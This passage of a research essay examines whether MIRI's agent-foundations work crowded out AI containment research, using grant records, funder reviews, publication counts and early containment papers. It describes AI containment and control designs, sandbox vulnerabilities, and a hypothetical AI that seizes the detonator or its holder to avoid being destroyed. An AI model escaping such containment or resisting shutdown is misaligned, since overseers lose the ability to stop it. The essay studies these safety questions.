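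The two grants most clearly for restricted systems went to Daniel Weld and Paul Christiano. Weld, at the University of Washington, received $200,000 to develop planning software that would avoid harmful side effects by not knowingly breaking certain norms while pursuing its goal. Christiano received $50,000 to study a system that does what a human operator would have done if involved, instead of pursuing a goal without oversight. The looser count also includes Thomas Dietterich's project on systems that become cautious and ask for help in unfamiliar situations, Francesca Rossi's on building safety constraints into decisions that people and machines make together, and Bas Steunebrink's on keeping a self-improving machine within limits.

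The two agent-foundations grants were $250,000 to MIRI, under Benja Fallenstein's name, and $36,750 to Ramana Kumar of Cambridge, who planned to build toy agents that used the partial solutions to the Löbian obstacle. The looser count also includes a $342,727 grant for Stuart Russell's project at Berkeley on aligning a machine's values with people's, because part of the project was a mathematical theory of how an agent with limited computing power should reason.

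Some of these grants could be classified differently. Fallenstein's summary gave only one specific example of what the MIRI project would study, an agent that does not resist its programmers' attempts to correct it. If that counts as research on restricted systems, the whole $250,000 belongs in that category, leaving agent foundations with Kumar's $36,750. The summaries also did not always match what the grants produced. FLI's list of publications from the programme includes Taylor's quantilizer paper and a paper on interruptible agents by Armstrong and Laurent Orseau, although neither was proposed in any summary. The list also includes at least five papers on agent foundations.

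On any reasonable classification of the grants, though, agent foundations received a small part of the money, about as much as restricted systems, and containment received almost nothing. The panel gave far more to other work, including $1.5 million to a centre for AI policy under Bostrom and about $1.2 million to seven projects on verifying AI systems or making them more reliable and secure. If MIRI's hold on the field's money had prevented containment research, more of it should have appeared among these grants, where MIRI had no such hold.

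Steunebrink's grant also shows that the panel did not simply defer to MIRI's approach. In his abstract, he argued that using proofs to make self-improving machines safe relied on unrealistic assumptions and ran into Löb's theorem. He proposed letting a machine make small, reversible changes to itself, testing those changes against experience, and putting the machine under pressure to see whether it kept to its designers' constraints. The panel gave him $196,650, more than five times what it gave Kumar to work on the proofs. The project is also evidence against a strong version of the untestability explanation, because in 2015 Steunebrink thought he could already test whether a machine would respect its limits.

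### The applications that failed

The call would be a much better test if the other 260 or so applications were public. They would show whether the panel turned down containment proposals or had none to turn down, in which case the shortage began with the researchers. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures had created, says the rejected proposals are confidential. It followed the process closely and added $1,186,000 when it saw that Musk's money would not cover all the good proposals.

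Open Philanthropy later reported that about eight of the 37 winners had been below the cut-off before its money arrived. Amodei, who sat on the review panel as Open Philanthropy's adviser, argued for 11 proposals to reach the second round, and ten did. Of those ten, four won grants, four were rejected, and two either withdrew or were rejected. Open Philanthropy didn't name any of these proposals, so containment proposals may have narrowly missed funding, or there may have been none.

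FLI's call for proposals may have discouraged experiments by favouring small requests. Its reviewers had advised the finalists that requests for less than $100,000 stood a better chance, and ten of the 32 research projects came in below that figure. The average budget was about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy expected a single graduate student to cost. Some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between the rounds, possibly because the sums were too small to justify the paperwork. Open Philanthropy thought this might partly explain why deep learning was underrepresented among the winners. A mathematician can do a good deal with $60,000, but building a secure enclosure and testing learning systems inside it takes engineers and computers. Small grants would therefore have favoured theory over containment experiments even if every reviewer had been keen on both.

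That 300 researchers applied weakens another explanation, that too few people were willing to work on AI safety for pay. But Open Philanthropy found fewer very strong proposals in the first round than it had expected, and by 2017 it had become more worried about researchers relabelling their existing work as safety research. Computer scientists had long worked on isolating programs and could easily have relabelled that work as containment research, so the absence of containment from the winning proposals is a little more surprising.

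### Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI

Open Philanthropy took unusual care when it first decided how much to give MIRI, in 2016. It considered $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for MIRI to hire four to six more full-time researchers, but gave $500,000 for one year. Its lengthy explanation of the decision shows what a well-informed donor thought of agent foundations at the time.

MIRI submitted five recent results, all from its agent-foundations work. Four concerned how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too much computation to prove or disprove, and the fifth concerned how a computer system can reason about computations like its own. Four technical advisers (Christiano, Steinhardt, Amodei and Christopher Olah) and eight outside academics reviewed the written papers. Separately, Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk, spent about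 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. The reviewers found most of the work difficult but unimpressive. The exception was a paper by Fallenstein and Kumar, which its outside reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written. Open Philanthropy compared the whole output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce without supervision in one to three years.

The advisers also doubted that solving the problems on the agenda would be crucial for safety. They agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning. MIRI had predicted that even if it had made real progress, the reviewers would probably not be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for. Open Philanthropy gave some money partly because it accepted that its judgement was uncertain.

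Two of Open Philanthropy's other remarks bear directly on crowding out, and the first is about researchers. It thought that supporting MIRI would increase the number of careful safety researchers, generally without drawing them away from places where they could do more good, such as the leading AI companies. If this was right, a researcher at MIRI was mostly an addition to the field. But Open Philanthropy presented this view only as an impression.

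In its second remark, Open Philanthropy said it believed that MIRI's way of writing about AI risk had often made mainstream researchers more dismissive of the problem, or reluctant to work on it for fear of being associated with MIRI. This is evidence, from a funder that knew both MIRI and mainstream researchers, that MIRI damaged the field's reputation. But the damage affected all kinds of technical safety research, so it cannot explain why containment did worse than, for example, research on learning human values, which mainstream academics did take up.

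The review also shows that MIRI could have used much more money. It spent $1.65 million in 2015, slightly more than its income of $1.6 million, and expected to spend up to $2 million in 2016. It had about $2.5 million in reserve. Soares told Open Philanthropy that with a budget of $3–4 million a year and two years of reserves, he would stop spending extra time on fundraising. Any money beyond that would go into prizes for open technical questions in AI safety, for which MIRI wanted $5 million. Another million a year would therefore have gone into more research of the kind MIRI was already doing.

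MIRI (2016) called the $500,000 its largest grant to date and said it would support work on both of its agendas. But Open Philanthropy supplied only a minority of MIRI's income that year. MIRI expected $1.6–2 million from other sources, including $300,000 it had recently received from one donor, Blake Borgeson. If donors did choose agent foundations over containment, they were probably individuals like him. Unlike Open Philanthropy, most individual donors do not publish the alternatives they considered.

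### Dewey's doubts and the larger grants

In 2017 Dewey explained why he was not persuaded by the central part of agent foundations, which tries to give a complete and principled account of how an ideal agent reasons and decides. His first doubt was whether the results would apply to real machines, since he could find no case where such an account had helped people design an AI system or fix its faults. The closest precedent was AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent with unlimited computing power. Some machine-learning researchers found it inspiring, but nobody seemed to have used it to make a working system safer.

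Dewey was also struck by how few AI researchers supported the work. He considered whether MIRI's unusual style and its position outside universities had put them off. Something similar seemed to have happened in philosophy, where he was fairly sure that MIRI had made a significant advance in decision theory that few philosophers had taken up. But the 2016 reviewers had mostly understood the papers they read, and had praised the one they found impressive. Other parts of MIRI's work, such as how to build an agent that accepts correction, had attracted more interest. So the researchers Dewey trusted preferred the part of MIRI's programme closest to restricted systems.

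Dewey gave the work about a 20% chance of significantly helping the people who build the first advanced AI, assuming it reached maturity and there was little other alignment research. He lowered this to about 10% after accounting for other research. The alternative he cared about most was training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. If Open Philanthropy had stopped funding MIRI and followed Dewey's preferences, the money would probably have gone to that research rather than to containment.

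Later that year, Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a much larger grant to MIRI of $3.75 million over three years, with a new aim of covering about half of MIRI's budget. The main reason was a very positive review of one result, "logical induction", a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. The reviewer was an outstanding machine-learning researcher with an interest in safety, and Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone of that standing who was so enthusiastic about MIRI's work. After hearing from its advisers, Open Philanthropy was still sceptical on balance, but it now thought the research had a real chance of turning out to be extremely valuable, partly because it was so different from everyone else's.

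Open Philanthropy had also made several other grants in the field by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement of MIRI's approach. Some of those grants were larger than MIRI's $3.75 million. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, eight times as much, and gave university groups almost $10 million at around the same time. Because it believed in funding a range of approaches, it had little reason to make containment researchers compete with MIRI for the same money.

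The grants of the next two years were less closely tied to agent foundations. In 2018, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $150,000 to help programmers move into AI safety. The money paid for three to six months of stipends and guidance, so it could have produced researchers for any part of the field. Open Philanthropy gave another $100,000 through MIRI to AI Impacts for work on strategy. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) records a February 2019 grant to MIRI of $2,652,500 over two years. A committee that supported effective altruism organisations (groups trying to do the most good with the resources they have) handled this grant. According to Good Ventures, it would pay for alignment research, a summer fellows programme, workshops for computer scientists and internships.

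Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $6.9 million in general support between 2016 and 2019. MIRI could spend it as it liked, and by November 2018 it was keeping most of its new results private. Outsiders can't say exactly how much of the later money went to agent foundations, how much to the new engineering work, and how much, if any, to restricted systems.

The strongest evidence that funding for agent foundations crowded out containment research would be a containment proposal that a funder rejected in favour of MIRI. Neither the account of the 2015 call nor the explanations of the MIRI grants describes one, but funders rarely discuss what they turn down. Open Philanthropy explained only one refusal in detail, its decision not to give agent foundations $1.5 million a year.

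### When agent foundations could have taken the money

The case that agent foundations crowded out containment by taking its funding is strongest for the period between MIRI's turn to mathematics in 2013 and the arrival of new funders in 2015. In 2014 MIRI spent all of the $0.95 million that Farquhar classed as technical. Its donors could have given to FHI, which had already published on oracles and also needed money. If they had all done so, and FHI had used the money for containment, the field might have had a containment programme of about $1 million a year. Both conditions are doubtful, because people who gave to MIRI had usually heard its argument that any containment would fail, and FHI spent most of its own budget on strategy. Still, in a field of two institutes, a few donors could decide whether a subject was studied at all, so displacement on this scale cannot be ruled out.

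Much less money was at stake in the 2015 call, even though there were more good proposals than money to fund them. The two grants mainly about agent foundations totalled $286,750, enough for about two more projects of average size. The panel could have found that much in many other places, including the $1.5 million for the policy centre. If a good containment proposal narrowly missed out, agent foundations was only one of many competing uses of the money.

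From 2016 onwards, agent foundations is unlikely to have taken money that would otherwise have gone to containment research. The companies funded their own safety teams and chose their own research topics. The largest charitable funder to publish its reasoning doubted the value of agent foundations, limited its first grant to MIRI to a third of the annual sum it had considered, and gave far more to other recipients.

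Funders in that period could have had a different reason to avoid containment. Owen Cotton-Barratt of FHI had won $119,670 in the 2015 call to study which safety projects deserved support. In an interview in the Future of Life Institute's *Optimizing AI Safety Research*, he warned that work done for distant scenarios might turn out to be "completely confused" because researchers had been thinking about the wrong kinds of systems. This resembles the untestability explanation, applied to donors. His concern applies less to boxes than to most safety research, since a box depends more on the computer around an AI than on the AI's design, but a cautious donor might still have waited until it was clearer what kind of system would need containing.

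A donor considering containment research would have lacked suitable projects, or conviction that the work was worth funding, more than money. A team of MIRI's size cost about $2 million a year in 2017. Three years of funding would have come to $6 million, a fifth of the grant to OpenAI, so a donor could have paid for a containment group without taking money from agent foundations.

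## What publication counts show

Papers show what researchers worked on, regardless of who funded it. If agent-foundations research crowded out containment research, the number of containment papers should have stopped increasing or fallen as agent-foundations papers multiplied. Three teams published counts of AI safety research between 2020 and 2022. None counted containment papers, so their results cannot test this prediction, although a sample of the data allows a small check by hand.

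### A few dozen papers a year

*TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (Riedel and Deibel, 2020) lists research on the safety of "transformative" AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society on a large scale. Riedel and Deibel wanted to help donors compare organisations, so they started with 17 that worked on safety, including MIRI, FHI, DeepMind and OpenAI, and tried to find every formal publication these had produced since 2016. They found about 360. The database also holds about 570 other items, such as older papers, blog posts and work from outside the 17, but they did not try to find all of these.

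Riedel and Deibel sorted everything into only two subjects. "Technical" safety covers the design and understanding of AI systems, and "meta" safety covers matters such as forecasting and governance. The 17 organisations produced 73 technical papers in 2019 and 50 in 2020. Including the papers they found from everyone else raises the totals to 92 and 82.

If 5% of the 73 papers had been about containment, that would have been only about four papers, so one productive author could have doubled or halved the number by changing subject. This fits the explanation that there was a shortage of researchers.

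The largest producers of technical papers were FHI, DeepMind, OpenAI and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. MIRI was not among them, partly because it had stopped publishing most of its results. So agent foundations probably did not dominate the field's formal publications in the late 2010s, whatever its standing.

Riedel and Deibel could not explain the fall from 73 to 50. They considered the pandemic and whether organisations had not yet reported their newest papers. Missing papers now look like the better explanation. Kirchner, Smith and colleagues extended the same list of preprints in *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022) and noticed a similar drop after 2019. They trained a program to recognise alignment papers and ran it on the AI section of a large preprint server. Including the papers it found, the number of preprints kept rising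 about as fast as the number of posts on the field's main forum.

The database has two gaps that matter more for containment than for most topics. First, Riedel and Deibel left out any paper that somebody would probably have written even without worrying about transformative AI. That rule makes sense for donors, but it excludes most computer security research on isolating untrusted programs, which Farquhar's estimates also left out. Papers on the foundations of decision theory for advanced AI were generally included.

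The second is the choice of organisations. Steinhardt complained in a comment that the database favoured groups like DeepMind and CHAI over doctoral students elsewhere. He gave the example of two 2019 papers with Dan Hendrycks as first author. The database included the one with DeepMind co-authors and missed the other, which had four times as many citations. Riedel replied that the bias was towards safety organisations of any size, because they could supply lists of their own work. A containment paper by university computer scientists would have entered the thorough part of the database only if one of the 17 organisations had employed an author or supported the work. Many of the groups outside MIRI's influence are therefore in the part that Riedel and Deibel covered least well, although these groups offer a better test of crowding out.

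Publication dates are a smaller problem. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a decision theory paper by Levinstein and Soares, had circulated since at least 2017, but it counts as a 2020 paper because a journal published it that year. All of MIRI's formal papers for 2020 had been preprints several years earlier. A plot of the agent-foundations papers in this database by year would therefore show activity in 2020 that took place much earlier.

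### What the search terms leave out

In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) searched much more broadly, covering work from 1985 to 2019 in the academic databases Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar. They wrote a query for each topic and adjusted it until about 90% of a sample of the results were relevant. They found rapid growth since 2015, most of it in research on making AI systems explainable. Interruptibility was among the smallest topics. They plotted the yearly totals but did not give exact numbers.

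Most of the papers counted were ordinary computer science. *Expert Systems with Applications* published more of the technical papers than any other journal (249), and "fuzzy systems" appeared as a keyword 929 times. Few of these researchers are likely to have cared what MIRI thought was important. If they had published a lot on containment while the groups around MIRI published little, that would have been good evidence of crowding out.

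None of the 13 queries mentions containment, boxing, oracles or low impact. None mentions agent foundations or logical uncertainty either, so the study cannot be used to compare the two programmes. Some papers from each programme may still be in the totals under another heading. The AI ethics query matched the phrase "friendly AI" and any document containing both "superintelligence" and "risk", so a paper on boxing a superintelligence and a paper on Löb's theorem could each have counted as ethics.

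The query for interruptibility has a different weakness. It matched only documents that contained "AI", "risk" and either "interruptibility" or "corrigibility". MIRI and FHI did much to popularise the last two words in this sense, and an engineer who worked on stopping a robot safely would probably have used other terms. The low count shows that few academics had adopted the vocabulary by 2019, but is only weak evidence about how many had worked on the problem.

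Juric and colleagues knew about containment but gave no reason for not counting it. Their recommendations for future research described containment through virtualization (running an AI inside a simulated computer) as a promising way to improve safety in the short term, and cited 2017 guidelines by Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy. They reported that they could not write a clean search query for some other topics, such as verifiability. Containment would have been at least as difficult, because "containment" is also used for epidemics and nuclear reactors, and "Oracle" is also the name of a large database company.

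### The largest cluster

Kirchner and colleagues found that "alignment foundations" was the largest of five branches of alignment research, with 988 of 3,201 items. Their method does not support the conclusion that foundations took up 31% of the field while containment had no branch.

The researchers gathered preprints and posts from the Alignment Forum, a curated website for alignment research that opened in 2018. A language model converted each item's title and abstract (or opening paragraphs, for posts without an abstract) into a list of 768 numbers, so that texts on similar subjects got similar numbers. A standard algorithm, k-means, then divided the items into five groups of similar texts. The researchers had to choose the number of groups, and they acknowledged that their choice was partly subjective. To name each group, they looked at who had written the most in it, then checked the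 name against the group's most common words.

| Cluster | Items | Share | Items by Stuart Armstrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment foundations | 988 | 31% | 154 |
| Value alignment | 670 | 21% | 54 |
| Tool alignment (such as language models) | 593 | 19% | 11 at most |
| Agent alignment | 567 | 18% | 22 |
| AI governance | 383 | 12% | 9 |

(The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. The study's own table of sources gives 2,845 items from the two sites, 356 fewer than the clusters contain.)

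With only five groups, a small topic like containment could not have had its own, so its papers went into whichever group they resembled most. The lack of a containment group means only that containment was not one of the largest subjects in the collection.

The 31% share covers articles up to March 2022, not only those from before 2020. Kirchner and colleagues found that the field grew from fewer than 20 articles a year in 2017 to more than 400, so recent work makes up much of the total. The early share of foundations research was probably higher. Kirchner and colleagues charted the clusters by year and concluded that the field began with foundations research, which agrees with Farquhar's budget figures for 2014. But the first topic in a field starts with a large share and loses some of it as others arrive, whether or not it held them back.

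Forum posts make up about three-quarters of the items in the table of sources. Counting items gives a post of a few paragraphs the same weight as a long paper. Kirchner and colleagues found that theoretical work tended to appear on the forum and applied work as preprints. A mathematician can produce two items by posting an idea one week and a correction the next, whereas a team that spends a year building a secure enclosure and testing agents in it may produce only one paper. Even if equal numbers of people had worked on agent foundations and containment, agent foundations would probably have produced more items.

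The five most prolific authors in the foundations cluster were Armstrong, Scott Garrabrant, Abram Demski, John Wentworth and someone who posted as "Diffractor". Together they have 444 credits, or up to 45% of the cluster, depending on how often they wrote with each other. Crowding out depends more on the number of people than on the number of posts. Without these five, the cluster could have been almost half smaller, but containment research could have gained at most the five researchers who would have replaced them.

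### Where to put Stuart Armstrong

Armstrong wrote 154 items in the foundations cluster, more than anyone else. He was also a leading author on oracles, and he proposed several designs for restricted systems while at FHI. The algorithm grouped texts by their wording, and Armstrong usually wrote about restricted systems in the terms of agent foundations, such as utility functions, probabilities and counterfactuals. The foundations total therefore almost certainly includes some of his work on oracles and low-impact agents.

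Armstrong's early report "Utility Indifference" (2010) shows how hard it can be to sort papers. Its abstract appears in *TAI safety research*, a small labelled dataset on Hugging Face. The report concerns an AI that people do not trust, so someone holds a detonator, ready to blow it up at the first hint of defection. A clever AI would respond by seizing the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposed making the AI value being blown up exactly as much as defecting successfully. It might still defect, but it would have no reason to interfere with the detonator first, since that would only complicate its plan.

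Armstrong's "Utility Indifference" could count as interruptibility research because its aim is to keep people able to stop the machine. It could also count as agent foundations because it does this by altering a utility function, or even as containment because the explosives in its example are a physical safeguard around the AI. All three labels are reasonable, but a count that allows one label per paper has to leave out two of them.

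A cluster's common words do not settle the matter either. "Oracle" appears in Kirchner and colleagues' word cloud for a cluster full of decision theory and counterfactuals, evidently the foundations cluster. Some uses surely refer to the question-answering AIs that Armstrong wrote about. But in mathematical logic an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no computer program can, and agent-foundations researchers also use the word in that sense.

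Removing all of Armstrong's items would reduce the foundations cluster to 834 items, or 26% of the collection instead of 31%. This overcorrects, because he also worked on agent foundations proper, so correcting for his work alone would give a figure between the two. Other authors' work, including Taylor's quantilizer, raises the same problem.

Sorting by organisation avoids some of these decisions but introduces others. Armstrong had ties to both FHI and MIRI. *2017 AI risk literature review and charity*, which a writer called Larks prepared for donors, credits his papers to FHI, while Riedel and Deibel split the credit for a paper equally among all the organisations associated with it. The only work that Juric and colleagues listed as a survey of interruptibility is *Corrigibility* (2015), by Soares, Fallenstein, Armstrong and Yudkowsky. A count by topic would treat it as research on restricted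 systems, but a count by organisation would credit most or all of it to MIRI. Anyone who used MIRI's output to measure agent foundations would then misclassify it as agent-foundations research.

### A small count by topic

The dataset with Armstrong's abstract has 50 entries. Its columns and labels match those of Riedel and Deibel's library, so it is probably a sample of that library. Twenty-eight entries are labeled "TAI safety research", which is few enough to sort by hand.

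A search of the entries' titles and abstracts for "containment", "boxing", "oracle", "myopic", "interruptibility", "corrigibility" and "low impact" finds no matches. A search for "agent foundations" finds one, a 2020 post by Taylor. Reading the abstracts gives different counts. The narrow count below includes an entry only if the topic is clearly its main subject, and the wide count adds closely related entries.

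| Topic | Narrow count | Wide count | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | 0 | 0 | none |
| Oracles and myopic agents | 0 | 0 | none |
| Interruptibility | 1 | 2 | Armstrong's report (2010); wide count only: a method that lets a teacher override a learning agent (2018) |
| Low impact | 1 | 1 | a way to penalise an agent's side effects (2019) |
| Agent foundations | 2 | 4 | Vingean reflection (2015) and Taylor's post on logical counterfactuals (2020); wide count only: a survey of AIXI (2012) and a post on whether rational agents must pursue goals (2018) |

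The table has two or three entries on restricted systems and two to four on agent foundations. Leaving out 2020 lowers the agent-foundations count to between one and three and does not change the count for restricted systems. The table omits one paper that could go under either heading, Caspar Oesterheld's 2016 proposal for backup goals that take over if an AI's main goals fail.

The result resembles how the Future of Life Institute split its 2015 grants. It suggests that restricted systems received a reasonable share of attention, much of it under names that a keyword search would miss. The broader interpretation does not show the same for containment in the strict sense.

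However, 28 entries are far too few to settle the question. If a tenth of the library's roughly 930 items had been about containment, that would be more than 90 papers, yet a random sample of this size would still have included none of them about one time in 20. The sample also cannot show a trend, because no topic has more than one entry in any year.

Larks's review gives a fuller picture of 2016 at the field's two oldest institutes, MIRI and FHI. Five of the MIRI papers it discusses are clearly agent foundations, on subjects such as Löb's theorem and how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. Two more arguably are. One formalises the argument that an AI with almost any goal will not leave people alone, and the other examines whether a rational agent would want to change its own goals. Under FHI, the review discusses two papers by Armstrong on interruptibility, one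 of them with Orseau of DeepMind. That makes five to seven papers on agent foundations and two on interruptibility. The gap is wider than in the sample, as one would expect at MIRI, and is weak evidence about groups elsewhere.

The review is also evidence of how this research was regarded. Larks gave credit to papers that nobody would have written without a concern for AI safety, and thought almost all of MIRI's work passed this test. Larks thought MIRI's new machine-learning agenda might be a mistake, partly because mainstream researchers were better placed to do such work. Containment would have done badly on the same test, since computer security already had plenty of engineers. The Future of Life Institute had used a similar criterion in its call the year before.

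Larks also wrote that interruptibility would not be enough in the long run, though it might buy some time. A donor who followed this advice would have preferred agent foundations to restricted systems. This could be crowding out through prestige, since praise for one kind of work made another look less worthwhile. But Larks gave reasons, which a reader could have accepted without thinking highly of MIRI. The next review, *2018 AI safety literature review and charity*, found that MIRI's published work had changed direction less than its announcement of the new agenda had suggested. This finding matched MIRI's own account of 2017.

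### What a full count would take

Riedel and Deibel released their whole database as a spreadsheet and suggested finer categories as a possible improvement. Someone could add these by reading about 930 abstracts, ideally with a second reader to check how often the two agree. Each item would need to allow several labels, so that Armstrong's detonator could count as both interruptibility and agent foundations. Papers and forum posts would need separate totals, and preprints would need to keep their original dates. The hardest part would be adding the computer security papers that Riedel and Deibel deliberately left out, because someone would have to decide which methods for isolating ordinary software would also have helped to contain an AI.

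Reading the papers no longer has to take long. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database built by giving the papers to an AI model, and the same approach would work on earlier ones. People would still disagree about the categories. One commenter objected that "adversarial robustness" was too broad a label and should be split by type of attack. A single label for every kind of control over an AI would also be too broad, since it would not distinguish a box from an oracle.

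## The papers on AI containment and the people who wrote them

Between 2012 and 2018, six people at universities wrote five papers mainly about AI containment. Few other publications before 2020 focused on it. The papers proposed plenty of engineering work, much of which didn't require advanced AI, but there is no sign that anyone built the containers they described.

### Yampolskiy's confinement problem

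Roman Yampolskiy came to AI containment from computer security. At the University of Louisville he worked mainly on behavioural biometrics, which identifies people by how they act, and on digital forensics. His *Leakproofing the Singularity* (2012) addressed the philosopher David Chalmers's question of how to keep a superintelligence from leaking into the outside world. Yampolskiy formally defined the "confinement problem", reviewed existing solutions and their shortcomings, and proposed a protocol for a more secure enclosure. He claimed only that the protocol might delay the harm from a superintelligence while people benefited from it.

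Yampolskiy did not consistently favour constraints. In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, also from 2012, he and Joshua Fox called it misguided to limit the harm from AIs by constraining their behaviour. They wanted a new science of "safety engineering" for building machines that maximise what humans value. Fox was a research associate of MIRI, and the paper carried the institute's name.

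About a year later, Yampolskiy used the same label, safety engineering, for something close to the opposite. He told MIRI in an interview that it meant treating an AI as a product and keeping it a tool. He thought nobody could program human values into a machine, because those values are inconsistent and keep changing. Muehlhauser, his interviewer, objected that constraints would not be enough for a fully autonomous machine with general intelligence. Yampolskiy agreed, but thought no method could make such a machine safe. He called confinement a temporary solution that would at best delay the full outbreak of problems, and he agreed when Muehlhauser asked whether that left no winning options.

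Yampolskiy's paper with Fox may show that MIRI influenced a containment researcher to move towards its own approach. If so, the influence did not last. By the time of the interview, Yampolskiy rejected the idea of a Friendly AI, and he had low hopes for confinement because he was pessimistic about controlling advanced machines in general. MIRI had earlier hosted him as a visiting fellow, and it published his objections at length. He was then crowdfunding a popular book on the dangers of superintelligence because, he argued, most people do not read research papers.

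### A funder's list of containment projects

The most detailed containment programme of these years came from a funder, the Future of Life Institute. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* was written for potential grantees around the time of the institute's 2015 call for proposals. It has more than three pages on containment and about one on keeping an AI's goals stable, which covers Löb's theorem and decision theory.

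The survey set four requirements for a container. The container should keep a superintelligent AI from having unlimited effects on the world, be hard to disable by accident, let people inspect the AI inside, and be something that AI builders would want to use. The survey described the last requirement in the most detail. A container should allow the same experiments that researchers could run without it, work on many kinds of hardware, and cause little loss of speed or convenience.

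The listed projects were practical. Researchers could compare designs for a box, build the best one and release it as open-source software. They could try to prove that its key parts worked as intended and offer prizes for finding flaws. They could also repeat Yudkowsky's AI-box game and document the strategies and outcomes, which his secrecy rule had prevented. The survey suggested managing the people in charge of a contained AI with methods used to control nuclear weapons, such as screening operators and requiring two people to approve critical decisions.

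Jim Babcock and János Kramár, who contributed project ideas to the survey, later wrote about containment with Yampolskiy. The institute also thanked MIRI for its technical agenda, and Muehlhauser, Soares and Yudkowsky for their help. So the main advocates of agent foundations contributed to a document in which a funder with money to give asked for containment research.

Nobody won a grant in 2015 to work on containment. The Future of Life Institute's competition was open to researchers at academic and other non-profit institutions, so university researchers like these could have applied. Some applicants told Open Philanthropy that they were unsure what kinds of research were eligible, but anyone who had read the survey would have known that containment was. Open Philanthropy favoured some of the funded directions, including transparency, robustness to changes of context, and early attempts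 to have machines learn what people value. It mentioned neither containment nor proofs about self-trusting agents. There is no sign that a preference for agent foundations kept containment out of the 2015 grants.

### Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy

Babcock, of Cornell University, and Kramár, of the University of Montreal, presented a first paper with Yampolskiy at a conference on artificial general intelligence in New York in July 2016. They argued that testing a human-level AI might itself be dangerous, so researchers would need a safe place to do it, and they wanted containment technology ready before anyone had to rely on it. In a longer version, *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2017), they explained why work should start early. Forecasts of technology are often wrong, good security takes years of review by independent experts, and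 changes to the design of widely used software take even longer. They concluded that it would be too late to start once human-level AI seemed imminent.

They agreed with the critics that containment was "not a long-term solution". It was meant to protect people while developers tested an AI that had better safeguards built in, such as a sound grasp of human values and a willingness to accept correction. An AI with both would not need a box, but software rarely works the first time, and a box would let developers find the faults before the AI could do damage. This is a stronger case for containment than Yampolskiy had made in 2012, because a box that holds only for a while is still useful if people spend that time fixing the AI.

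Earlier writers, Yampolskiy among them, had generally assumed that the AI in the box was superintelligent. They therefore accepted only measures that were secure in theory, such as letting it answer a few yes-or-no questions. Babcock and colleagues called this heavy containment and pointed out that researchers were unlikely to put up with it, least of all in a race against rivals. They added two cheaper grades:

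- **Light containment** uses ordinary tools, such as firewalls and virtual machines, that are simple and convenient. It suits a group that does not yet have a dangerous AI and needs only to make sure that one does not get out before anybody notices a breakthrough.
- **Medium containment** slows the work somewhat but keeps costs within the same order of magnitude. Outside supervisors might watch the system in real time, for instance, and practise with drills.

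They said their guidelines were the first to deal meaningfully with these two grades. That changed the question from whether any box could hold a superintelligence to how much containment a given system needs, which is easier to make progress on.

Babcock and colleagues' main practical proposal was a prototype container, with source code and instructions. It would combine different kinds of existing tools so that a flaw in one would not compromise the whole. It would also have to run the machine-learning software that researchers already used, on many connected computers and on graphics processors. None of the existing tools had been designed for this, so the work would have been slow and fiddly. Babcock and colleagues worried as much about convenience as about security, because a researcher who found the container a nuisance might disable part of it.

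In a small piece of empirical work, they searched a public database of software flaws and found that every major sandboxing or virtualization product they looked at had had a critical flaw within the previous two years. They thought engineers could probably fix all the flaws that people could easily find, but saw no reason to think any of these products would hold a smarter-than-human AI.

Babcock and colleagues left open a conflict between containment and value learning, the research on teaching AIs human values. An AI needs information about people to learn what they want, but a cautious operator would withhold much of that information. Babcock and colleagues expected value learning's need for information to take priority, so containment would have to rely more on other safeguards. This was a real conflict between containment and other safety research, but it did not involve agent foundations.

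The money came from within the AI safety community. The three thanked Jaan Tallinn and Effective Altruism Ventures for funding the project, and Yampolskiy thanked Elon Musk and the Future of Life Institute for funding part of his work. Tallinn had been unsure in 2011 how useful tripwires were, but he was now helping to fund research that included them. The acknowledgement doesn't list amounts, and the institute may have been funding other work by Yampolskiy. Still, while MIRI was growing, at least one containment project found a donor who knew the field well.

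### Pittman's group in Maryland

The last two papers came from Capitol Technology University in Laurel, Maryland, and their authors had no apparent ties to MIRI or FHI. In *A Cyber Science Based Ontology for Artificial General Intelligence Containment*, Pittman and Soboleski (2018) complained that the literature used too many definitions and described AI in overly human terms. They proposed an ontology, a list of the concepts a field needs and the relations between them. To build it, they collected academic papers on containment, picked out keywords as candidate concepts, and used the keywords' frequency to work out how the concepts were related.

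Pittman and Soboleski's scheme has 32 entries on five levels. The top level has three kinds of agent: humans, artificial general intelligence, and the "cyber world" in which the other two meet. The scheme treats containment as a relationship between these agents that either stops one from disrupting the cyber world without authorisation or keeps that world in balance during a conflict. Pittman and Soboleski left checking and refining the scheme to later work.

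It is hard to see how an engineer could use this ontology. It classifies intelligence as either narrow or general, and an agent as either having autonomy or lacking it. These categories are too coarse to address how much protection a system of a particular ability needs, which is the question behind the three grades of containment.

A second paper, *Stovepiping and Malicious Software* (Pittman, Espinoza and Crosby, 2018), reviewed the literature and warned that if engineers build each safeguard separately, the safeguards will not share information and will leave gaps between them. ("Crosby" is evidently Soboleski under a later name.) The paper also suggested that a narrow AI might guard a more general one. But Pittman and colleagues thought the language for describing containment was "not yet of a fidelity sufficient to pursue a practical application". Neither paper acknowledges any funding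 or reports an experiment.

That remark describes a shortage of clear concepts, which people can work on without an AI, so it gives little support to the untestability explanation. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy also had concepts clear enough to specify a prototype a year earlier.

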